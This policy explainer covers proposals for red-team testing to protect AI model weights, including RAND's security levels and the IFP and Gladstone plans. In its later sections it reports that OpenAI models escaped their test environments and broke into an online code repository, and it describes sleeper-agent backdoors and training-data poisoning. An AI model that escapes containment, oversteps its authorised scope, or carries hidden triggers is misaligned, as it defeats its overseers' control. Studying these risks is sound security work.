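# Red-team testing requirements in think-tank proposals for protecting AI model weights

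## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

A red-team testing requirement is a rule or recommendation that an organisation should let skilled attackers try to break into its computer systems and report how far they got. Between 2023 and 2026, several research and policy groups recommended such tests for the companies that build the most capable AI models. They were particularly worried that a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or an employee might copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its capabilities. A staged attack is one way to find out whether a company's defences would stop such a theft.

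Much of the vocabulary in these proposals comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND sorted attacking operations into five grades and defined a matching security level for each. Later writers often cite a level by number alone, such as "SL5".

### What a thief gains by copying weights

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights using very large amounts of data. The trained model is, for practical purposes, a set of files. RAND (2024) put their size in the terabytes for frontier models (the most capable ones of their time). When a customer asks the model a question, the developer's servers run the text through calculations that use the weights and send back an answer, so the customer never receives the weights. For example, in an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing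 LLM model weights*, OpenAI wrote that it gave outsiders its most capable models only through an API (a connection over which a customer's software sends requests and gets answers) and shared their weights only with its partner Microsoft.

This arrangement lets a developer watch what people ask for. A thief who copies the weights out of the developer's systems, a step known as exfiltration, runs the model on other machines, where the developer sees nothing. Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND study, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that anyone who holds the weights can also remove the other main restraint, the model's refusal of dangerous requests, by training the model a little further. Nevo took that lesson from Llama, the Meta model whose weights leaked in 2023. He thought there was very little to learn about theft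 from the leak, since Meta was giving the weights to nearly anyone who asked and planned to release them anyway.

Training a model also costs far more than running one. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with a finished model. The GPT-4 training bill would therefore pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures date from 2024, but the argument depends only on the gap between the two costs. A thief would still need computers to run the model and would have to know its architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. Nevo said this is not always fully possible, but called the remaining obstacles small compared with training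 a model from scratch.

Nevo addressed the objection that a stolen model soon goes out of date. For economic competition between countries, he partly accepted it but added that the theft could still be worth years of progress to the thief. He rejected it for the risk that somebody uses the model to cause a disaster, because the stolen copy stays just as dangerous after its maker has built a better one.

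RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to guard than a model's architecture. Many people need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Terabytes of weights are harder to move unnoticed, and hardly anyone needs to read all of them to use the model, so a developer can force nearly all use through narrow, guarded interfaces. RAND left out models whose weights the developer has published, because guarding any one copy would be pointless.

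### Kinds of staged attack

Security professionals use several names for authorised attacks, and the differences matter when a proposal asks for one of them.

Penetration testing is an authorised search for ways into a system, usually within an agreed scope. A company might ask a firm to spend two weeks looking for out-of-date software on its public servers and list what it finds.

A red team is given a real attacker's goal, such as stealing the weights, and chooses its own route within the rules. RAND traced the start of the breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, to a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years. A red team told to reach the stored passwords, and allowed to test employees' own devices, might have checked that computer, while testers contracted to examine only the company's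 servers would not have.

Adversary emulation is red teaming that copies the methods and resources of a particular kind of attacker. Testers could copy the SolarWinds operation, which Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris and which investigators attribute to a Russian espionage group. The attackers broke into the company that made a widely used network-management product and hid a backdoor in its updates, which about 18,000 organisations downloaded. The attackers picked more than 200 of these organisations, left their malware dormant for about two weeks, and then ran each intrusion by hand. They kept their access for an estimated 14 months before anyone noticed. Testers emulating that group against an AI developer would start with a corrupted update from one of its suppliers and would need to be just as patient.

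In these proposals, "red teaming" means test attacks on the computers, buildings and people around the weights. AI companies also use the term for asking a model awkward or malicious questions to see whether it gives harmful answers. Prompts can still play a part in attacks on the weights. RAND counted 38 routes that an attacker might use to steal weights, including requests that trick the software around a model into running the attacker's code, and "model extraction", in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's answers. RAND left out prompt tricks that run no code because they are less likely to help anyone steal weights.

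### Attackers, from OC1 to OC5

RAND's scale of "operational capacity" (OC) grades single operations by the people, time, money and prior access behind them.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
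| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access; insiders have far fewer resources but real access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
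| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state resources |

The figures mark the top of each grade, since RAND's wording covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one it describes. The titles are only examples of who might belong in each grade, and RAND's definition takes precedence where the two disagree. Each grade also includes the capabilities of the grades below it. RAND used "state resources" to mean such things as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. In the top two grades, the staff include people who recruit human sources or break into buildings.

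The scale grades operations, so one country can appear at two levels. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers their few highest-priority operations. Whether a developer faces OC5 operations therefore depends on how badly a state wants its weights.

OC3 is unusual in grouping criminal gangs with disgruntled employees. RAND put them together because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Nevo used a calculation to explain the insider threat, the danger from people with legitimate access, to Rodriguez and Harris. If a company lets 50 employees read the full weights and is 98 per cent sure of each one, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance of a leak. The calculation assumes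 the employees act independently, and nobody measured the 98 per cent, but it explains why RAND wanted few people to have that access.

RAND describes the OC3 gang as working for "several months" and the OC5 state for "years". If those mean six months and three years, the gang's ten people put in five person-years and the state's 1,000 people put in 3,000, which is 600 times as much. The state's budget is up to $1 billion, 1,000 times the gang's $1 million. That is up to $1 million per person, compared with $100,000 for the gang.

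For some attacks, extra resources hardly matter. RAND's experts gave both OC3 and OC5 operations the top score, a more than 80 per cent chance of success, for social engineering, which means tricking staff into giving something away. For other attacks, the estimates differed widely. The experts gave OC3 a 20 to 40 per cent chance of having zero-days available at scale, and OC5 more than 80 per cent. Zero-days are software flaws unknown to the vendor and defenders, and therefore unpatched. The chance of getting an agent hired by the target company was at most 20 per cent for OC3 and more than 80 per cent for OC5. The chance of gaining digital access to an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection, was 20 to 40 per cent for OC3 and 60 to 80 per cent for OC5.

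These scores are rounded expert opinions about an average technology company with ordinary protection, and a success means one useful step towards the weights, which may still leave the attacker far from stealing them. But the scores suggest where an affordable test would be most informative. Testers with modest means can imitate the trickery and the exploitation of unpatched software that attackers at every level use. They would find it much harder to imitate a stock of unknown flaws or an agent who applied for a job two years ago. Nine of the 38 routes have the minimum score for every attacker up to OC3 and a higher score at OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text gives the number as eight).

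### Protection, from SL1 to SL5

Each security level (SL) takes its definition from the operations that a system at that level should defeat. RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that it estimated to be the minimum, and every benchmark includes the measures of the levels below. The definitions, with a few of the measures, are these:

- **SL1:** a system that "can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1)". Logins need more than a password, and the company logs access to sensitive assets. Much of this comes with any modern cloud platform.
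- **SL2:** a system that "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", meaning OC2 attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. Weights stay on servers and never sit on staff laptops. Insiders fall outside this definition, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.
- **SL3:** a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3)". Authorised people can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The benchmark asks for two independent security layers, an independent layer being a defence that should hold even if every other one has failed.
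- **SL4:** a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations" of attackers such as intelligence agencies and the leading state-sponsored groups (OC4). Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are, and the independent layers rise to four.
- **SL5:** a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5). Outside production use the weights sit on a completely isolated network. There are eight independent layers.

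The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the lower levels. Up to SL4, a system "can likely" thwart the attacker, while at SL5 one could plausibly claim that it does. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, that some of the necessary equipment still had to be developed, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. It also warned that strength against one type of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A developer with excellent software security may still have its weights stolen through a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine.

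A company can therefore carry out every measure in a benchmark and still fall short of the definition, because the definition concerns the outcome of an attack. RAND offered the benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a compliance standard. Staged attacks are one of the few ways to get evidence about how a real attack would turn out, and RAND included such testing in its benchmarks from SL2 upwards.

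*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which are harder to contain than weights because they exist in conversations, documents and people's memories. It renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and called the new ones ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at the same time. Here, "SL" alone refers to the protection of weights.

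### The documents in order

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank whose researcher Josh Wallin peer-reviewed RAND's final report, published reports on AI security during the same years. The other main documents came out in this order:

- **2023:** RAND published an interim version of its study. VentureBeat reported about 40 routes of attack in it.
- **February 2024:** Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, dated its action plan 26 February. The plan is the work of Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the US State Department had commissioned it in November 2022, and its public release followed on 11 March. The title page makes clear that the views are the authors' own and not the government's.
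- **2024:** RAND published its final report, which it revised in June.
- **2025:** The Institute for Progress (IFP), also a Washington think tank, published several papers, among them IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, in which Nevo called for a national effort to reach the top level.
- **March 2026:** The SL5 Task Force (2026), a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, dated version 0.1 of its standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, put it out as a paper on 8 May, and the task force updated its own edition on 4 June.
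- **July 2026:** RAND published its extension to algorithmic insights.

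## Testing by government hacking units: the Institute for Progress proposal

RAND's 2024 study recommended, among other measures, that AI companies let outside specialists attack their systems. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which Nevo, the study's leader, wrote for IFP in 2025, asked the US government to have its own hackers attack those systems.

The Institute for Progress describes the idea in two sentences under the heading "Elite red team operations". Each quarter, the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. Their staff would use zero-days, enter buildings and deceive employees. In some tests, they would start with an insider's credentials to find out whether the defences stop a rogue employee. Companies would then have to repair critical weaknesses quickly.

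Nevo did not specify which systems count as strategically important, how soon companies must make repairs, or what result they need to pass. He wrote that adoption of the security tools in his wider programme could be "required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily", depending on need. But he identified no legal basis, such as a statute or a contract, for requiring companies to take part or make repairs, and the government cannot insist on repairs without one.

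The exercises are part of a proposed national programme that IFP says would run for two to three years. A companion scheme would gather intelligence on foreign threats to AI systems and speed up security clearances for key people in industry. Nevo also wanted a civilian agency to run test benches for AI hardware, where engineers could try side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Attackers would target a whole working company only in the quarterly exercises.

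RAND had recommended third-party red-team exercises that simulate relevant attackers, which a company can buy from a security firm. Nevo proposed instead that the government order the test and that its own staff carry it out. His argument about markets supports only the government ordering the test. He argued that a company bears just a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises its AI systems, and that a company which spends heavily on security alone falls behind its competitors. As evidence he cited Google DeepMind, which then planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

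Both reasons suggest that companies will buy too few tests, or easy ones. A government could deal with that by paying commercial testers or requiring companies to hire them. Nevo's case for government attackers therefore depends on his other claim, that they can do things commercial testers cannot.

### What government attackers could add

Nevo wrote that commercial penetration testing "cannot replicate" the advanced techniques of state-sponsored operations. RAND's experts gave scores that support this claim for zero-days and planted agents, where they rated a top state far above a criminal gang, but not for social engineering, where they rated the two the same.

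Much of the state's advantage lies in getting the first foothold. A company that wants to know what would happen next can let a hired tester in, an arrangement that security firms call "assumed breach". For the routes where states have the greatest advantage, the substitutes might look like this:

| Route | What a government team could bring | A hired firm's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | Working attacks on flaws that nobody else knows | The company opens one server to the testers, as if a flaw had let them in |
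| Air-gapped networks | Equipment and experience from real operations | The company lets the testers plug a device into the isolated network |
| Recruited or planted staff | Officers who recruit sources for a living | A cooperating employee gives the testers an ordinary account |
| Suppliers | Means to intercept equipment or corrupt a vendor's product | The company puts a harmless change into an update and sees who notices |

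These substitutes test the later defences well, because a tester who starts behind one of RAND's independent layers is checking the next. But they cannot show whether the first step would have worked or been noticed. If the company hands the testers a tampered server, it does not learn whether its own staff would have caught that server on delivery.

No tester can use every method available to a state. Nevo's list of attack routes includes extortion, armed break-in and military takeover, and no US agency would blackmail an American engineer as part of a test.

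Agencies also know more about real operations because they watch foreign intelligence services at work, while hired firms rely largely on methods that have become known, often long after the attack. Commercial testers could learn some of this if the government cleared them to see it, and Nevo wants faster clearances. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon keeps losing top cyber talent to better-paid private jobs, so security firms can hire people who once did this work for the government. Those hires leave the government's tools and access behind.

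AI has since given commercial testers some skills that used to require a large expert staff. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. It gave AI models a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems, and told them to take control of the research domain. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

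A security firm could easily afford that price, but the network was easier to attack than a well-run AI developer's would be. No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

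Unknown flaws are also getting cheaper to find. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of offensive red-teaming customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which drew on other outlets, OpenAI said the model had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, covered 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, slightly more than the whole budget of an OC3 gang on RAND's scale. These are OpenAI's claims about a product it sells, and the reports differ on whether the model wrote working attacks for all 948 issues or only patches.

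If the claims hold up, zero-days will become a weaker reason for using government attackers. These attackers would still have advantages that take people and time, such as planting agents, intercepting equipment and building up access over years.

### The Defense Department's red teams

Government red teams already attack working networks inside the US Defense Department. The department's instruction *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) sets the rules for how they operate. The NSA certifies each team after evaluating whether it can imitate real adversaries with minimal risk to the networks. Cyber Command then accredits the team to operate across the boundaries between the department's networks. Team members may be military staff, civilians or contractors. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) reported that the department issued the rules partly to close gaps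 in earlier guidance.

Two of Nevo's three agencies therefore already license red teams, but only for the department's own information networks. Even there, the official responsible for a system must authorise each event, and a team needs explicit permission from Cyber Command to work on another branch's part of the network.

The teams have three roles. As testers, they attack systems that the department is buying, sometimes openly and with the owner's help. As aggressors, they play the enemy in military exercises, imitating a particular foreign group where possible. As assessors, they attack live networks while only a few "trusted agents" know what they are doing. Nevo's exercises would be closest to the assessor role.

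The trusted agents sign non-disclosure agreements and may not reveal, without permission, when an operation starts or which machines it will target. The teams report their activity through a central military headquarters so that commanders can tell a staged attack from a real one. Afterwards, the team describes the weaknesses it found and how it used them. The organisation then writes a plan for when and how it will correct them. The department's branches must record whether they accepted, reduced or removed each weakness. A commander can therefore leave a weakness unfixed, which is looser than Nevo's demand for rapid repair of critical findings.

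These rules bind soldiers and officials in the same department, while the Pentagon uses contracts to bind private companies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) requires the heads of the department's branches to ensure that every cloud contract includes independent, realistic testing by one of the Pentagon's certified red teams.

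An AI developer could accept the same term, and it would have a financial reason to do so. IFP put the value of AI-related federal contracts at $4.6 billion by August 2023. But a contract of this kind would naturally cover the systems that serve the department. The same weights may also be stored on research computers outside the contract, and a thief could steal them from there.

### Bringing the agencies into private companies

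The Defense Department has much less authority outside its own networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* names the Department of Homeland Security as the lead federal department for protecting critical infrastructure. Military cyber forces may help protect it after a major attack only when someone with the authority directs them to. The FBI handles domestic counterintelligence, and Arnold (2025) thought in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that a planned NSA security guide for AI companies would succeed only if the FBI cooperated.

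The CIA is the hardest of the three agencies to include. The National Security Act of 1947 denies it police powers and "internal security functions". Executive Order 12333, which has governed US intelligence agencies since 1981, allows it to conduct electronic surveillance inside the country only for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance. It is legally unclear whether a staged attack on a private company counts as "testing".

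The executive order also bars intelligence agencies other than the FBI from conducting most physical searches in the United States without consent, so a company's permission would remove much of the legal difficulty. The CIA could also lend its methods and trainers to a team led by the FBI or a civilian agency, since its skills matter more to the exercises than its leadership. Congress could go further and explicitly authorize the exercises, which Nevo's plan would require anyway if companies could not refuse.

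The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, and an AI company can authorise attacks only on what it controls. Its weights may be stored in another firm's data centre. The software suppliers, the landlord and the employees whose home computers might offer a way in would each have to agree. A test limited to those who agreed could miss a route like the one in the LastPass breach, where the attacker got in through an employee's home computer.

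Somebody must also pay for any harm the testers cause, since they might crash a service that customers depend on or read customers' private conversations with a model. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over its employees' negligence, but it excludes many decisions that involve official judgement, which might well include planning an intelligence exercise. The usual remedy is a written agreement, signed before the exercise, specifying the permitted targets and who covers any damage. Such an agreement works only with companies that sign it, and the least secure companies have the most reason to decline.

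Zero-days are a problem for these tests because getting a flaw fixed also makes it less useful to the NSA. Suppose the NSA enters a developer's network through an unknown flaw in a widely used server program. If it tells the company, the company will want the vendor to fix the program, and the fix will also reach the NSA's foreign targets. If the NSA keeps quiet, the company stays exposed and the rule about rapid repair has no effect. Even using the flaw is risky, because the company's logs may record it. The government already faces this choice whenever it finds a flaw. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies decide together whether to disclose it.

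Agencies will be reluctant to use their best software flaws on a practice attack, but they have other options. They could use flaws they have already decided to disclose. They could look for flaws in the developer's own software, which they could disclose without losing access to foreign targets, since no foreign target runs it. They could also ask the company to give them access to a server, although a hired firm could run that test too. AI models that make flaws easier to find also reduce the problem, because an agency that can find more flaws depends less on each one, and a secret flaw is worth less if a rival's model is likely to find it soon.

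An attacker who gets far enough to steal weights, even in a test, will probably also see the company's source code, training methods and plans. The NSA also has its own interest in the models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency wants access to every AI model, and it has a key role in a government programme of voluntary model tests. Stanciuc (2026) covered the White House's completion of that programme in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The tests measure how well a model can hack, not whether anyone could steal it. A company that shares its models for those tests might still hesitate to give the same agency an employee's login. Foreign customers could object too, and spies would want any written report on how to break into an AI developer.

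One precaution would be to have the testers target a decoy, a file of random numbers the same size as the weights and guarded the same way. They could then demonstrate a successful theft without taking the model. The government could also keep the testers apart from the staff who collect intelligence, have them sign non-disclosure agreements like the Pentagon's trusted agents, and keep the reports on the company's premises. These steps would protect the weights better than the company's training methods, because testers who had read about those methods would remember them, and the company would have to trust promises about how that knowledge would be used.

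The agencies may not have enough people. After the SolarWinds breach, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) wrote in its *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter that the department's red teams were "stretched thin" and could not routinely imitate sophisticated rival states. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, published in 2026, DOT&E was still asking for more red-team members and for testers who knew more about cloud systems and AI, the two subjects that matter most at an AI developer.

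Cuts have made matters worse. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the acting head of both Cyber Command and the NSA had told lawmakers that an expected 8 per cent cut to his command would be "impactful". In 2026 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that staff cuts at DOT&E, which also arranges red-team support for the military, were limiting its oversight of weapons programmes.

RAND's scale gives a rough idea of how many people the exercises would need. Suppose five developers each accept four exercises a year. If each of the 20 exercises used 100 people for three months, the staffing of an OC4 operation for a quarter of its usual length, the programme would need 500 people all year round. At OC5, with 1,000 people on each exercise, it would need 5,000. That is about one in twelve of the roughly 61,000 military and civilian staff GAO counted in the Defense Department's cyberspace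 operations in 2025, but most of those people are not elite attackers, as the count includes units that run ordinary communications networks. The smaller programme looks feasible if the government makes it a priority, but the larger one would compete directly with real operations for the same experts.

AI agents could do part of the testing, but they might stray beyond their assigned targets, which would be a serious risk on a network that holds valuable weights. In the summer of 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI models escaped the closed environments in which the company was testing them and broke into part of a large online repository of AI code. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident and added checks on out-of-scope work.

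Human testers can also do damage, since a "live-fire" exercise runs on the computers that serve customers and train new models. A crash during a training run could destroy days of work, and a staged break-in at a guarded building could get someone hurt. Defenders who know that exercises happen every quarter may also mistake a real intrusion for another test.

The Pentagon accepts similar risks on its own live networks, and uses reporting rules and trusted agents to keep testers from being confused with real intruders. A company could add a 24-hour phone line for its security chief to check whether an intruder is part of the exercise. The hackers could try riskier attacks first on the small prototype data centres that Nevo also proposed, which would run finished models but not train large new ones. A crash there would do less damage, but a new site with a small staff would have fewer old accounts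 and forgotten copies of the weights for the hackers to find than a company that has grown fast for years.

These difficulties favour a narrower programme than Nevo's. Hired firms could regularly test most routes, with the company giving them access that a state would have to break in to get. Government teams could test less often, with the company's written consent, and cover the attacks that depend on human agents, interception or secret knowledge of a foreign service. This would save scarce staff and limit what the agencies see. However, a voluntary programme may never reach the companies that most need testing.

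### A red team for tampered models

Miyazono, in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, another essay in the same IFP series, also wanted the Defense Department to organise attacks on AI companies, mainly because he worried about tampering. He used "sleeper agent" to mean a model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, makes it do something its makers never wanted. He described a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to put hidden weaknesses into the code it wrote when its instructions mentioned a certain year. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

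A thief has to get the weights out of the company, but a saboteur may be able to tamper with a model without entering the company at all. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and an attacker can plant pages there for them to collect. Even perfect protection against copying would not prevent this, so testers have to examine the training data and the finished model as well as the network around them.

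Miyazono proposed a new AI Security Office. The secretaries of defense and commerce would choose its director, and an official from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run its attacking and defending teams. In a 180-day, $250 million pilot, attackers would try to slip harmless but detectable material into training data, and defenders would try to catch it. By the end, the attackers would demonstrate the technique on released models.

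Miyazono's pilot would overlap with Nevo's exercises in one of its seven tasks, an attempt to gain access to AI companies' systems and model weights. He proposed two contractors for each task at $10 million per contractor, so $20 million would go to two teams trying to break into the companies. Each team would have as much money as RAND allows an OC4 operation, but only about 90 days between its funding and the scheduled exercise, while an OC4 operation can take a year.

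Most of these attackers would be hired from outside the office, where Miyazono expected to spend about 80 per cent of the budget. His list of possible attackers included the NSA's AI Security Center and commercial firms such as Mandiant and Trail of Bits. He also suggested recruiting people who had become known online for getting chatbots to break their rules. Nevo argued that only government hackers could imitate those of a top state, but Miyazono was content for the government to pay and coordinate private ones.

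He modelled the pilot loosely on Eligible Receiver 97, a US government exercise that exposed weak networks and poor coordination and led to the task force that preceded Cyber Command. But his listed measures of success were the quality of the studies and forecasts, the results of the data tampering and the "value" of the scheduled exercise. None of these measured whether the attackers had reached the weights, so the pilot could count as a success without anyone learning how hard the weights were to steal.

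## Testing as a legal condition: Gladstone AI's action plan

Gladstone AI's *Defense in Depth* proposed licences for developers of the most capable models, backed by civil and criminal penalties. The government could use these licences to require staged attacks that companies could otherwise decline. The plan's executive summary repeatedly calls for better security but does not mention red teaming or penetration testing. It does not specify who would run tests, how often, which attackers a developer must withstand or what would count as passing.

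### What insiders told Gladstone

The State Department commissioned the plan in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Gladstone's account, reposted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. GZERO Media gave the date as November. According to VentureBeat, Gladstone's founders were Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run AI start-ups, and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department executive. Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on the plan and consulted more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies.

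The brothers told The Washington Times (2024) some of what they had heard. Employees worked on their laptops at a nearby Starbucks, and some people ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. One insider recounted a conversation in which a company's security official dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's own had appeared in China. The brothers were baffled that anyone expected a thief to reveal what it had stolen. A state that wanted a model for its own hacking operations would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

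The brothers withheld the companies' names to protect their sources, so outsiders cannot check any of these stories. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department called Gladstone's work one of many sources it might consult.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who reviewed the full plan section by section in *On the Gladstone Report*, found the evidence of theft thin because nobody had reported a stolen model turning up anywhere. He thought it unlikely that every thief had kept a stolen model hidden, and guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt to steal one. Edouard Harris, by contrast, told The Washington Times that thieves were stealing American work "on a routine basis".

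Neither side had enough evidence to settle the matter. The lack of known stolen copies proves little if the best thieves hide them, and anonymous complaints about laptops do not show that anyone took the weights. A staged attack would show whether a theft was possible and whether the company would have noticed it, though it would not reveal past thefts.

### From interim rules to a licence

Harris and colleagues arranged their recommendations in five "lines of effort", which move from executive action to legislation and treaties. The table lists the security-related steps. The executive summary proposes no staged attacks, so the last column is an inference about where they could fit.

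| Step | Who would act | Main instrument | Where a staged attack could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim safeguards, in the first one to three years | The executive branch, through an AI Safety Task Force | Mandatory rules for responsible development and adoption | A rule that developers must hire outside attackers |
| Standards | Government funders and standards writers | Safety and security standards, regularly reviewed | A common method for running and scoring the attacks |
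| Licensing, after four years or more | Congress, through a new Frontier AI Systems Administration | Rules and licences for developing and deploying models | A test before the agency grants or renews a licence |
| Liability | Congress and the courts | Civil and criminal penalties | Test results as evidence of care or neglect |
| International safeguards | Governments together, through an International AI Agency | Monitoring and verification | Foreign or joint inspectors |

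Gladstone AI wanted the interim rules because it thought ordinary lawmaking would be too slow. VentureBeat quoted Jeremie Harris as saying that the plan fixed its general frameworks and left some details for later so that it would not go out of date quickly. That may explain why the summary does not mention testing. But developers cannot know what a licence would require until those details are settled, and a weak regulator could require only a short questionnaire.

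The plan's reasoning gives a regulator a strong motive to test security. Harris and colleagues measured safety partly by "breakout" time, the time somebody would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best existing one. Their worked example aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Limits on chips and on large training runs can lengthen the breakout time, but a thief who copies the weights skips the training, so the entire 18-month delay depends on the security of the companies that hold the model.

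### Which models, and what a breach would cost

The full plan sorts models into tiers, mostly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. In the example that Mowshowitz discussed, Tier 2 began at 10^23 operations, Tier 3 at 10^24 and Tier 4 at 10^25. A model could also reach Tier 3 by scoring 70 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though that score doesn't measure how well its developer guards the weights.

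Gladstone AI's action plan described a leak of Tier 3 weights as "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". It described Tier 4 models as too dangerous to develop for the time being, because people might lose control of them. Tier 4 models would be the most tempting targets for a foreign state, but no one could legally develop them, so security rules would mostly protect Tier 3 models.

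According to Mowshowitz, developers would have a legal duty of care that covered safeguarding their weights and preventing unauthorised use, and people harmed by a breach could sue. A developer could protect itself against strict liability (responsibility for harm regardless of fault) by choosing to put its model in Tier 3 and accepting that tier's obligations. Serious violations, including defying an order to stop and breaching certain conditions, would be crimes. In an emergency, the government could suspend licences, demand precautions or impose a general moratorium, and companies could sue for their losses if the action later proved unjustified.

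These penalties would apply to a real theft or to disobedience. If a regulator made staged attacks a condition of the licence, refusing one would be a breach, but the regulator would have to decide separately whether losing to the testers was one too. Heavy penalties for losing would encourage companies to choose gentle testers and narrow targets, while no penalty would let a company fail year after year.

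Liability alone could encourage some testing, because a developer could use a record of regular red-team tests and quick repairs to show in court that it had taken care. But the same record could hurt a company that had left a serious weakness open, so its lawyers might prefer to skip the test or keep the findings out of writing. A licence that required testing would stop companies from skipping it, and a rule that protected honest reports from use in lawsuits would weaken the motive to leave findings unwritten.

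### Lessons from nuclear licences

American nuclear power plants must already undergo staged attacks as a condition of their licences. In a separate study of security at AI companies, RAND looked for lessons in the rules for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that government agencies and industry groups had created these rules because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

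Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must evaluate the security of each power plant at least every three years, with exercises in which a mock force attacks the site. The attackers simulate the "design basis threat", an official description of the enemy that a plant must be able to defeat. The commission must guard against conflicts of interest that could influence the result and ensure that the plant corrects material defects in its defence. The law therefore covers nearly all the details missing from Gladstone's summary.

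Another of the commission's regulations excuses nuclear plants from designing protection against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The company must be ready for a determined armed gang, while the government takes responsibility for hostile states. An AI licence that copied this division would require protection only up to about OC3 on RAND's scale, and would exclude the OC4 and OC5 operations that worry Gladstone most unless Congress explicitly included them.

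The division makes sense for a nuclear plant, since no electricity company could be expected to repel an army. It suits model weights less well, because an intelligence service can steal them through a supplier or an employee, with no attack for soldiers to repel. The company's own defences would have to notice the theft. A licence could still divide the work by requiring companies to withstand attackers up to a certain level and the government to help test and defend against stronger ones.

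### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerned the compute thresholds. Mowshowitz cited an estimate that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the example thresholds would have put a model already in wide use in the forbidden tier. He thought duties to protect weights should start no lower than 10^25 operations, and more likely at 10^26. He considered 10^27 the lowest realistic threshold for an outright ban.

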